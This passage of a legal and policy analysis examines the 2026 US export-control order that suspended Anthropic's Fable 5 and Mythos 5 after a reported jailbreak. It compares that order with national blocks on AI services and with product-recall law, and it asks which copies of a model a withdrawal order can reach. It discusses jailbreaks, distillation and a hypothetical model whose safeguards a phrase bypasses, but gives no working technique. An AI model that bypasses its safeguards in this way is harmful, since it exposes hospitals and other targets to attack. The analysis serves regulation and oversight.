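A French tourist chatting with Fable in San Francisco is a harder case. The deemed-export rule covers the release of "technology" or source code, and a user sees neither the weights nor the model's design. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal anything. The rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that if giving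 someone object code is not a release, answering their questions can hardly be one.

The exclusion of object code doesn't help with users abroad, because sending a program out of the country in any form can be an export. Anthropic's best argument about those users would be BIS's advice on cloud computing. An early BIS opinion quoted by Timewell found that a company providing computing power ships nothing to its customer and "is not required to inquire about the nationality of the customer". The June order in effect made Anthropic inquire about nationality. As deButts explains in *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*, BIS confirmed in an opinion of 13 November 2014 that letting customers use controlled software only in the cloud does not export it to them.

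Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* notes that these opinions depend on the facts of each case and that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules, so they do not settle the matter. But the House of Representatives seems to have understood the law in the same way. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein points out that the House thought this necessary because the controls had not traditionally applied to such use.

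The government has not had to defend its reading in court, but commentators have suggested two replies it might make.

It might argue that users can extract a model's abilities through "distillation", which means training another model on its answers. A rival that sent Marlin millions of questions could copy much of what it does without having the weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The risk is real, but distillation takes a very large number of questions, so the risk is a stronger reason to limit suspiciously heavy users than to bar ordinary ones, such as someone who asks for a recipe.

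Alternatively, the government might argue that the models' answers are the exports. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers an answer that helps someone build a tool for cyberattacks. This argument avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But most answers contain no such information, and Lutnick's letter imposed the requirement on the models themselves without naming any controlled item they might help to build.

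Anthropic had another possible defence, an exception for software already widely available to the public. The Harvard Law Review essay considers this defence plausible. But Anthropic can't easily say that it has already distributed the model to the public while also relying on the main argument, that users never receive the model.

It is unclear whether other laws would have served the government better. The Treasury's sanctions rules cover some cloud services, but the emergency-powers statute behind them protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

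Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", while Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible. Their disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the framework applies reasonably well to model weights but poorly to ordinary use. Nearly everyone who lost access was an ordinary user, so the order mainly affected the kind of use for which its legal basis was weakest.

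Anthropic complied anyway, and the penalties help to explain why. Under the Export Control Reform Act, an individual who wilfully breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years. Executives might risk a company fine under the EU's AI Act, but few would risk prison. Anthropic had also filed confidentially for a stock-market listing weeks earlier, and a long fight with the government could have put off investors.

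### The terms of the models' return

Anthropic's technical staff began meeting officials in Washington within days. The government first eased its restrictions on 26 June, though Fable stayed offline. In a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" now allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos. He listed the partners in an annex and, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

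The model with fewer safeguards came back first, for users the government had approved. This suggests that officials cared at least as much about who had access as about the flaw in Fable's safeguards.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. According to Spencer Fane, his letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and promised no hearing or appeal.

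Anthropic said that, as part of the arrangement, it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. It promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quickly report serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for joint research. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July and was due to return to other companies' clouds later.

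Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, the June jailbreak would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. With an agreed scale, both sides could have debated on 12 June how severe the jailbreak was, instead of whether the company was taking it seriously.

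The order also made a voluntary arrangement less voluntary for other companies. An executive order of 2 June had invited developers to show the government new models before release and expressly disclaimed any compulsory licensing. At the July hearing, Kessler told the House that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process. OpenAI had already limited its 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners.

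### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic negotiated, but Legion LegalTech, a US customer that had built its platform on Fable, sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and interfered with its contractual right to use Fable (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). It also argued that Fable and its answers were protected informational materials.

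Legion would have faced an obstacle before the question of remote access arose, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Legion would probably have had to show that the department had acted entirely outside its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that it had acted unreasonably.

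The court never ruled because Legion dropped the case after access returned, as its lawyers explained in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The department can therefore still use the same reading of the law again. Another short order might also end before a court could rule on it.

### What Congress wanted to know

Members of both parties were cautious about the order from the start. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order* reports that Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, agreed that advanced cyber capabilities were a national security matter but worried about harm to American companies and allies. Senator Angus King, an independent, wanted to know whether the administration's known hostility to Anthropic had played a part. The Pentagon had labelled the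 company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year after a dispute over military use of its models, and Anthropic was challenging the label in court.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities. They also asked when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic and whether they had invited it to act voluntarily. Answers to these last two questions would resolve the dispute about the 90 minutes.

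Five Democratic senators raised many of the same points in August, which suggests that the administration had not publicly resolved them. In their letter (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026), they accepted that the government may have had real security concerns. They asked what opportunity a company would have to rebut the evidence or appeal, and how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. They also feared that customers would turn to Chinese models if American ones could be withdrawn without notice, and they wanted Congress to write a proper statute.

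### Orders that blocked a service in one country

Other governments have acted against AI services under privacy or internet-content laws. None of these actions stopped a model worldwide.

| Case | Authority used | Time to take effect | Duration | What users lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, United States, 2026 | Export controls | Under five hours | About 18 days, or 14 for approved Mythos users | Both models, worldwide |
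| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | EU data protection law | About a day | 28 days | The chatbot in Italy |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | EU data protection law | The app left the stores a day before the order | No end date set | New downloads of the app in Italy |
| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | Recommendation under privacy law | About two weeks after the first inquiry | 72 days | New downloads of the app in South Korea |
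| Grok, Indonesia, 2026 | Rules on online content | The same day | 22 days | Ordinary access in Indonesia |
| Grok, Malaysia, 2026 | Communications law | The same day | 12 days | Ordinary access in Malaysia |

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data and objected that ChatGPT did not check users' ages. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets data protection authorities limit or ban processing. The Garante announced the order the next day, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy that night because it could not run the chatbot there without processing Italians' data.

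An order about data thus led to a shutdown of the service, much as an order about nationality did three years later. OpenAI could limit the shutdown to Italy because it could estimate users' locations from their internet addresses, which is much easier than checking their citizenship. The model kept running, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used an OpenAI model, still worked in Italy.

People soon found ways round the block, and use of tools for evading internet blocks rose. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries and found that the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days, then recovered. On 11 April the Garante told OpenAI to make changes that included providing clearer privacy information, giving people a way to object to the use of their data in training, and adding an age check.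 OpenAI restored the service on 28 April.

The Garante had less success dealing directly with DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. On 28 January, it asked DeepSeek how the company used Italians' data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and on 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data immediately. At first, people who already had the app could still use it, and the website still worked. DeepSeek's open-weight models remained available to download.

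South Korea's privacy regulator got a more limited but more orderly result. It sent DeepSeek questions at the end of January 2025 and then recommended that the company suspend the app while fixing its privacy practices. DeepSeek agreed and stopped new downloads on the evening of 15 February. Existing users kept the app and the website stayed open, so this was a withdrawal but not a recall. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

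Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia blocked it the next day. Both countries had internet providers cut off access, and both objected that people were using Grok to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Malaysia's regulator had already sent xAI and the social network X two notices and found their replies inadequate. The Philippines followed in the middle of the month and kept its block for about a week.

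Blocking through internet providers is fast because it doesn't require the company's cooperation, but it is easy to get round. Users in Malaysia could still reach Grok through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, or by changing a setting on their device. The blocks probably had more effect by putting pressure on the company. Within days, X announced new limits on editing images of real people. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X promised further safeguards. Indonesia warned that it would block Grok again if X broke its promises.

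## What do product-recall laws show about forced withdrawal?

Companies carry out most product recalls themselves, usually knowing that an authority could order one or punish them for delay. When a company refuses, a binding order can take years, as it did in a US case against Amazon. Even after a recall begins, many buyers never return the product or have it repaired. Remote software fixes can avoid this problem, as when Tesla updated about 1.8 million cars within four months of announcing a recall in December 2023. Recall law is therefore a fairly good guide to AI models that run on their providers' servers, but a poor guide to models that people have downloaded.

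### Four recall systems compared

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees household goods, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicles, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical products and most food. In the EU, national market surveillance authorities enforce the General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied to most consumer goods other than food since December 2024.

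| Products and authority | When a company must report | What the authority can order if the company refuses | Emergency power |
|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer goods (CPSC) | Immediately, in practice within 24 hours | Stop sales, warn buyers, and repair, replace or refund, after a formal hearing | Sue in federal court, where a judge can order a recall |
| US vehicles (NHTSA) | Five working days after finding a defect | Notify owners and fix the defect, after the company has had a chance to respond | No power of its own to order cars off the road |
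| US food (FDA) | 24 hours, if the food is likely to cause serious harm | Recall, after the company has had a chance to act voluntarily | Stop distribution at once, with a hearing within two days |
| US medical devices (FDA) | 30 days after learning of a death or serious injury, or five working days if the danger needs urgent action | Recall, after a chance for a hearing | Stop distribution and use at once, with a hearing within ten days |
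| US medicines (FDA) | 15 days for a serious, unexpected side effect | No general power to order a recall | The Health Secretary can suspend a medicine's approval |
| EU consumer goods (national authorities) | Immediately, once there is reason to think the product dangerous | Withdrawal or recall | Act first and hear the company afterwards |

Under the U.S. Code's *Substantial product hazards*, manufacturers, distributors and retailers must report dangerous defects, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can order any of them to run a recall. Since 2008 the CPSC, rather than the company, has chosen whether the company must repair, replace or refund the product. The CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions* sets a 24-hour limit for reporting, but lets a company that is truly unsure whether it must report take a reasonable time to investigate first.

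The CPSC can order a recall without a hearing only if it has sued over an "imminently hazardous" product, which the U.S. Code defines as one that poses an imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury. If the judge finds that the product isn't imminently hazardous, the CPSC must cancel its order. In less urgent cases, a court can stop sales for up to 30 days at a time while the agency's hearing continues.

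Either the manufacturer or NHTSA can decide that a vehicle has a defect. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) explains that the manufacturer must then offer a free remedy and write to owners within 60 days of reporting the defect. If the remedy isn't ready, the manufacturer sends a first letter about the danger and a second when owners can book the repair. In urgent cases, manufacturers advise owners not to drive the car, or to park it away from buildings, but owners can ignore the advice.

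Congress gave the FDA its general power to order food recalls only in 2011. The FDA issued its first order under this power in April 2018, after Triangle Pharmanaturals refused to recall products containing kratom, a plant-based drug, that had tested positive for salmonella. The FDA still can't order the recall of most medicines, though it can for some products, such as vaccines and controlled drugs. If a manufacturer refuses to recall any other medicine, the agency can warn the public or ask a court to seize the stock.

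EU authorities normally ask the company to act first, and must arrange the withdrawal or recall themselves if it doesn't. The AI Act's ten-working-day hearing period for model providers comes from this system. A consumer whose product is recalled can usually choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund.

### Why companies agree to recalls

The CPSC rewards companies for acting quickly. Under its Fast Track programme, described in *How to Conduct a Recall*, a company reports a defect and starts a recall within 20 working days. In return, according to CPSC guidance, staff don't make a preliminary finding that the product is hazardous. Companies want to avoid such a finding because injured customers could use it in court.

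The CPSC issued 542 recalls and warnings in 2025, the most in its history, but Mondaq's *CPSC Pivots in the Name of Pragmatism* describes litigation to compel a recall as relatively rare. The agency sometimes drops these cases, as it did in March 2026 with a complaint it had brought four years earlier against Leachco, a maker of infant loungers. When a company won't cooperate, the CPSC can warn the public on its own, which is much quicker than a hearing but doesn't get consumers a refund.

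Vehicle recalls give a better idea of how much official pressure matters. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) classes 123 of that year's 997 recalls as "influenced", meaning they followed the agency's involvement. These covered about half of the 31 million vehicles and parts recalled. Manufacturers seem to deal with most small defects unprompted but to need more persuading when a recall is expensive. This is discouraging for AI, because a company's best-selling model is the most expensive one to withdraw.

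### Amazon and the contested order

On 14 July 2021 the CPSC authorised a complaint against Amazon over goods that other companies sold on its website. They included carbon monoxide detectors that could fail to sound an alarm, hair dryers without protection against electrocution, and children's sleepwear that broke flammability rules. Amazon had stored and delivered the goods through its Fulfilled by Amazon service. It argued that this did not make it a "distributor" under the law and that it therefore had no duty to recall them (Claims Journal's *Agency Puts Onus on Amazon for Sale of Hazardous Third-Party Products* (2024)).

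According to CPSC's *Amazon Ordered to Implement Notification and Refund Remedies*, an administrative judge found that Amazon was a distributor, and both sides appealed to the agency's commissioners. In July 2024 the commissioners ruled unanimously against Amazon, in a decision that the CPSC said covered more than 400,000 products. They issued their final order on 16 January 2025. Amazon sued two months later and complained that the agency had "granted itself summary judgment" after bringing the case itself (Amazon, 2025).

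Amazon and the CPSC discussed a settlement for several months, but on 24 November 2026 a federal court in Maryland ruled for the CPSC. The ruling came more than five years after the complaint, and Amazon could still appeal. The company told Dow Jones that it was reviewing its options and had already carried out many of the remedies, according to Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026).

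The delay was less dangerous than it sounds, because Amazon had taken most of the products off sale and refunded buyers before the case began. Withdrawal was fairly easy, but recall took years of litigation, much of it about what Amazon still owed people who had the products at home. Product Safety Letter's *Amazon-CPSC Settlement Pushed Back to at Least April* (2026) lists among the disputed points whether Amazon's earlier notices were good enough and whether the CPSC could make refunds conditional on proof that the buyer had destroyed the product.

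The dispute over who counts as a distributor could easily recur with AI. If Marlin runs on a cloud company's machines, the cloud company stores the model and delivers its answers, much as Amazon stored and delivered the hair dryers. The CPSC could pursue Amazon because its statute covers distributors as well as manufacturers, but Article 93 of the AI Act mentions only the provider. To avoid another five-year dispute, a legislature could state in the statute whether cloud resellers have their own recall duties.

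### Tesla and the remote remedy

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot on 13 August 2021, after 11 incidents involving emergency vehicles parked at the roadside. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must stay alert and ready to take over. In June 2022 the agency moved the investigation to a more advanced stage. It eventually found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part.

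According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), NHTSA told the company in autumn 2023 that it expected a voluntary recall. Tesla agreed on 5 December "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It filed the recall a week later, for just over two million cars, and planned to start sending out a software update at about the same time. The update made warnings more prominent and could suspend drivers' use of the steering feature if they repeatedly failed to pay attention.

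The investigation took almost 28 months. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that the remedy then reached 90% of the cars by the end of March 2024 and 98.8% by the end of 2025. No owner had to visit a garage. Faster delivery helped only after the two sides had agreed on the remedy, and an AI regulator would probably find the same.

An installed update may not fix the defect. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a second investigation, described in its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), because of crashes involving updated cars and the results of its own early tests. Tesla had said that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. The agency also wanted to know why Tesla had sent out apparently related updates outside the recall.

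The last question matters for hosted AI models because companies can change them at any time. A provider might add a filter for Marlin's odd phrase without telling anyone. That would protect people sooner than a formal recall, but a regulator wouldn't learn that the fault had existed, and outsiders couldn't check whether the filter worked. Regulators do sometimes close a case after a software fix. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) describes one that ended after a series of updates, though there the agency knew what Tesla had changed.

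### The Boeing 737 MAX and the emergency stop

A Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed minutes after take-off, killing 157. Other countries began grounding the aircraft, but on 12 March the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it had no basis to do so. The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) recounts that the FAA reversed its position and grounded the aircraft the next day. By then more than 40 countries had acted, according to MIT Technology Review's *An emergency order has now grounded Boeing 737 Max jets*, and Boeing supported the ban.

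The FAA's order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), took effect immediately. The FAA hadn't established what caused either crash. It relied on wreckage and satellite data showing similarities between the two flights, which it said justified investigating "the possibility of a shared cause". The law let the FAA issue such an order once it found an emergency related to air safety. An airline that ignored the order could lose its licence to operate. Anyone with a substantial interest in the order had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

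The FAA also planned for the disruption by letting aircraft already in the air finish their flights and letting airlines get permits to fly empty planes to storage or for repairs. An order to stop Marlin could make similar allowances for hospitals. The FAA published its reasons with the order, whereas the US government did not explain the danger in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

The grounding took effect within hours partly because airlines and regulators know where every airliner is. Fewer than 400 of these planes were in service worldwide, and only a few U.S. airlines flew them. The FAA ordered the operators to stop flying them, so it did not need Boeing to retrieve the planes.

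Getting the planes back into service took 20 months. Boeing had to change the design, including the flight-control software that had pushed both aircraft's noses down. The FAA also had to approve each US airline's new pilot training, and airlines had to service their parked planes. An authority that stops a product before understanding the fault may have to keep it off the market for a long time. Few AI models would still have many customers after 20 months, because newer ones would have replaced them. An emergency order against a model could therefore be permanent in practice, even if it was meant to be temporary.

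### How many recalled products get fixed?

Recalls lead to a remedy for almost three-quarters of affected vehicles, on average, but for a far smaller share of toys and household goods. NHTSA's annual report puts the average completion rate for vehicle recalls begun in 2024 at 73.4%, measured after five quarters. For recalls from 2018 to 2022, the agency also calculated a rate that gives more weight to larger recalls. That rate was 62.1% for cars and other light vehicles from the major manufacturers.

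These figures are probably a little high, because NHTSA leaves out vehicles that manufacturers report as scrapped, stolen or exported, and it can't independently check the manufacturers' numbers. Owners may also have to wait for a remedy. Between 2021 and 2025, manufacturers had a final remedy ready within two months in 79% of recalls, but those recalls covered only 53% of the recalled vehicles, and most of the other owners kept driving while they waited.

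Recall completion rates for child seats, tyres and other equipment in 2024 ranged from about 12% to 57%. NHTSA attributes the gap between equipment and cars mainly to registration. States keep records of who owns each car, while a manufacturer may not know who bought a tyre.

Recalls of household products are even less effective. CPSC staff reported in 2017 that recalls corrected only about 6% of the products already in consumers' hands. *Too Much to Recall* (2024), from the consumer advocacy group Public Interest Network, gives a similar estimate of 6 to 10% and attributes the low rate to lack of awareness, indifference and the trouble of claiming a refund. The nonprofit Kids In Danger found that people had returned, repaired or destroyed 22% of the children's products recalled in 2022, according to WHIO-TV.

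### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has come closer than any product-safety agency to recalling an AI model. It enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, along with some privacy laws. Since 2019 it has required several companies to delete algorithms or models built with data they obtained or used unlawfully. Lawyers call this "algorithmic disgorgement", after the remedy that makes wrongdoers give up their profits.

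The first such order, in December 2019, required the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy data it had collected deceptively from Facebook users, and any algorithms derived from that data. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition and had kept photos from closed accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the models it had trained on those photos and confirm under oath that it had done so.

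Later orders were similar. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed in 2022 to destroy algorithms built with data that its weight-loss app collected from children without their parents' consent. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance, after its system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. It also had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to delete theirs.

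These orders show that an authority can require a company to destroy a model, but they would be hard to use against a dangerous one. The FTC required deletion because the company had misused data. If Marlin's maker had trained Marlin on hospital records after promising not to use them, the FTC might seek deletion even if the model was safe. The odd phrase alone would not justify deletion if the maker had obtained all its data lawfully, though the FTC could still act if the maker had misled customers about Marlin's safety.

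Size is another difficulty. The models in these cases were small and specialised, and their owners could do without them. Deleting a general-purpose model because of a small share of its training data would destroy a very expensive product that millions of people use. Alessandro Achille and colleagues surveyed less drastic methods in *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023), such as training a model in separate parts so that a company can discard only the affected one. Another approach, machine unlearning, is meant to remove the influence of particular data from a finished model. But *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns that the model may still produce similar material by combining what it learned from other data.

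A regulator worried about Marlin's odd phrase would face the same problem, because removing every document about hospital networks from the training data might not stop the model from working out an attack.

### How far does the comparison with AI models hold?

Recall law depends on someone being able to identify a defect, and a regulator could do this for a model even though nobody can open one up and point to a broken part. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) argues that AI products often don't work as claimed, and compares this with the faulty goods that the food, medicine, car and aviation industries have long had to deal with. The Tesla recall supports the comparison. The defect was that Autopilot's controls might not prevent foreseeable misuse by drivers, and NHTSA found no broken part in the cars. A regulator could describe Marlin's fault in much the same way, and test for it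 by typing the phrase.

Rare, scattered errors are harder to treat as defects. If Marlin gives bad medical advice once in 5,000 answers, a regulator would have to decide whether that is a defect or an ordinary limit of the technology. The regulator would want to know how often doctors and rival models make the same mistake.

An agreed safety standard would make decisions about forced withdrawal easier. According to Product Safety Letter, nearly half of the CPSC's recalls in 2025 involved products that broke a federal rule, up from about 14% between 2016 and 2020. It's much quicker to show that a hair dryer lacks a required part than to argue about whether its risk is reasonable. No comparable rule limits how easily a model's safeguards can be bypassed, and Anthropic and the US government disagreed in June 2026 about how much one jailbreak mattered.

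Recall law can work without detailed standards. Of the 997 recalls in NHTSA's 2025 figures, 727 concerned safety defects and 270 concerned breaches of a federal standard. The agency and manufacturers can usually settle whether a risk is unreasonable by looking at crashes, complaints and similar vehicles. An AI regulator could build up comparable experience, but its first cases would probably be slow and heavily contested.

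The provider of a hosted AI model can trace its users more easily than a toaster manufacturer can, because it knows which accounts use the model. Downloaded weights are harder to trace than toasters, and the proof of destruction at issue in the Amazon case would mean little for them, since someone could film themselves deleting the file and keep a copy on another machine.

Remote disabling also differs between hosted models and downloaded weights. A provider can cut off a hosted model on its own, so the completion rate could be close to 100%, higher than Tesla's. According to NHTSA's annual report, manufacturers could fix only about 4.4 million of the 29 million vehicles they recalled in 2025 at least partly through over-the-air updates. A provider has no remote connection to downloaded weights unless it built one in, and a skilled user could probably remove it.

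Customers often depend on a model much more than on a hair dryer. A person with a faulty hair dryer can get a refund and buy another the same afternoon. A hospital that has built Marlin into its software might need weeks to test a replacement, which might behave differently. Cars are a closer comparison, and most vehicle recalls let people keep driving while they wait for a repair. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), which proposes ways for AI companies to respond to dangerous faults after release, urges them to get better at removing models quickly while limiting the harm that removal causes.

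The comparison with product recalls is weakest when people want the flaw. Recall laws rely on owners usually wanting to avoid a danger once they learn of it. Parents who learn that their child's pyjamas are flammable will want to throw them away. A criminal who learns that Marlin can write attacks on hospitals has a reason to keep it, and a refund won't change that. Some Tesla drivers may similarly have preferred their cars without the extra warnings added by a recall. But most of those drivers were also risking their own lives, while someone attacking a hospital from another country risks very little.

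Even the recall notice could do harm. US law normally requires a notice under a CPSC order to identify the product and describe its hazard. That helps the owner of a faulty carbon monoxide detector, but a notice that quoted Marlin's odd phrase would reveal it to attackers. The CPSC can leave out details it considers inappropriate, and an authority recalling a model would need the same freedom. It could name the affected version without explaining the fault, but attackers would then know which file to look for.

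## Which copies of a model can a withdrawal order reach?

A withdrawal order can reach nearly every copy that the provider runs itself. It can reach copies on other companies' servers if those companies cooperate, as cloud resellers did in June 2026, but it can't recover weights that people have already downloaded. In the EU, its reach also depends on which authority is acting. The Commission deals with the model's provider, while the AI Office or a national authority deals with products built on the model.

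The table applies this to Marlin, the hypothetical model with a phrase that bypasses its safeguards.

| Copy of Marlin | Whom EU authorities can order to act | Who can switch it off | What may survive if the provider complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's chatbot and API | The provider | The provider | Service outside the EU |
| Older versions still on sale | The provider | The provider | Any version the order doesn't cover |
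| Cloud reseller's copy | The provider | The reseller | The copy, if the reseller refuses |
| Fine-tune on a cloud service | The provider, or a customer who has become one | The cloud company or the customer | The fine-tune, if nobody treats it as Marlin |
| Fine-tune on a customer's machines | The provider, or a customer who has become one | The customer | The fine-tune |
| Product built on Marlin | The product's provider, sellers and professional users | The product's maker, or whoever serves the model to it | The product, running on another model |
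| Downloaded weights | The provider | Each holder | Every copy already downloaded |
| Provider's internal copies | Probably nobody | The provider | All of them |

### The provider's own service and its older versions

Marlin's maker can switch off its own service without anyone's help, but describing what it must switch off is harder. Developers often sell several versions of a model at once and let customers "pin" one, so that their software keeps using it after a newer version comes out. If the Commission requested the withdrawal of "Marlin 2.1" alone, customers pinned to Marlin 2.0 could keep using it, and the odd phrase might work on that version too.

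Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run, the first and usually most expensive stage of training, counts as the same model. A request to withdraw that model could therefore cover both versions 2.0 and 2.1. Marlin 1, which came from an earlier run, would need its own request. The Commission would still be wise to list the versions by name to avoid disputes about which ones it meant.

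The US Commerce Department avoided a similar gap in June 2026 by naming both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Customers then had to find out where their software used either one. In its guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check model names, aliases and fallback rules, because a system might send requests to one of the models even if nobody had chosen it by name.

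### Did cloud resellers cut off Fable 5?

All the main resellers appear to have stopped offering Fable, at least two of them on the day of the order. Their response is the best available test of whether an order addressed to a provider can reach copies on someone else's machines.

The Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic, but Anthropic did not run every copy of Fable. AWS had offered the model since 9 June through both Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS, the latter operated by Anthropic (AWS, 2026). Anthropic could presumably close its own platform, but it had to ask Amazon to withdraw Fable from Bedrock.

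At 9:26 pm Eastern time on 12 June, about four hours after the letter arrived, AWS posted a notice saying that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions". The outage-tracking site Pingoru preserves the notice in *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), and Reuters reported it in a brief, *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*.

Anthropic's own API was still working at that point. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable a short message about once a minute. He received his last answer just before 9:58 pm and an error message at 9:59 pm. AWS had announced the cut-off half an hour before that, although its notice doesn't give the time Bedrock stopped.

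Companies further down the supply chain also suspended the model. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, suspended Fable on 12 June in every version of its coding assistant, Copilot (GitHub, 2026). Vercel, whose gateway passes customers' requests to many companies' models, said in an undated notice, *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, that it had suspended Fable for everyone and did not know whether the model would return.

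The evidence for Google and Microsoft's cloud services is less direct. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list Fable's arrival on 9 June but not its suspension or return. Microsoft likewise added no suspension notice to its launch announcement for Foundry, its service for business customers. But Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it would "re-enable access on AWS, Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry", so the model had evidently been unavailable on all three. The exact times of the suspension at Google and Microsoft remain unclear.

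The resellers kept selling Anthropic's other models throughout. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) notes that Microsoft announced the general release of Claude in Foundry on 29 June, while Fable was still offline. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a post on the blog of the Japanese technology company Classmethod, reports that Fable was working on Bedrock again by 1 July.

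### Would a European request work as well through resellers?

The June order was an easy test of whether a withdrawal order can reach resellers, because the big ones were American companies with their own duties under export law. A company that knowingly helps someone break an export control can itself be liable. Amazon had also reported the jailbreak in the first place, so it had little reason to resist.

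A request under Article 93 of the AI Act would pose less risk to a reseller, because that article mentions only the model's provider. The Act defines "distributors", a category for other companies in the supply chain, as suppliers of AI *systems*, so a cloud company that offers Marlin as a bare model probably isn't one. If the reseller ignored the withdrawal, the Commission could fine Marlin's maker for not doing enough, but would have no obvious way to fine the reseller under the rules on models.

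The outcome would then depend on the contract between the two companies. A reseller might point to promises it had made to its own customers. AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5* gives 9 June 2027 as the earliest date Bedrock would retire the model, after a legacy period of at least six months. A reseller with similar terms for Marlin might want to give hospitals that notice. Marlin's maker would need a clause letting it demand immediate removal when an authority requires it.

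Developers seem to have enough bargaining power to get an emergency stop clause. Before anyone could use Fable on Bedrock, they had to agree to let AWS share their data with Anthropic, which required the data to be kept for 30 days to check for misuse. A developer that can insist on that can probably insist on an emergency stop too, though a smaller developer might find it harder.

### When does a customer become a provider?

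Under the Commission's guidelines, a customer who fine-tunes Marlin usually becomes a provider in its own right only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the Commission wants a new provider to withdraw its version, it must send that provider a separate request, because a request to Marlin's maker doesn't bind the new provider.

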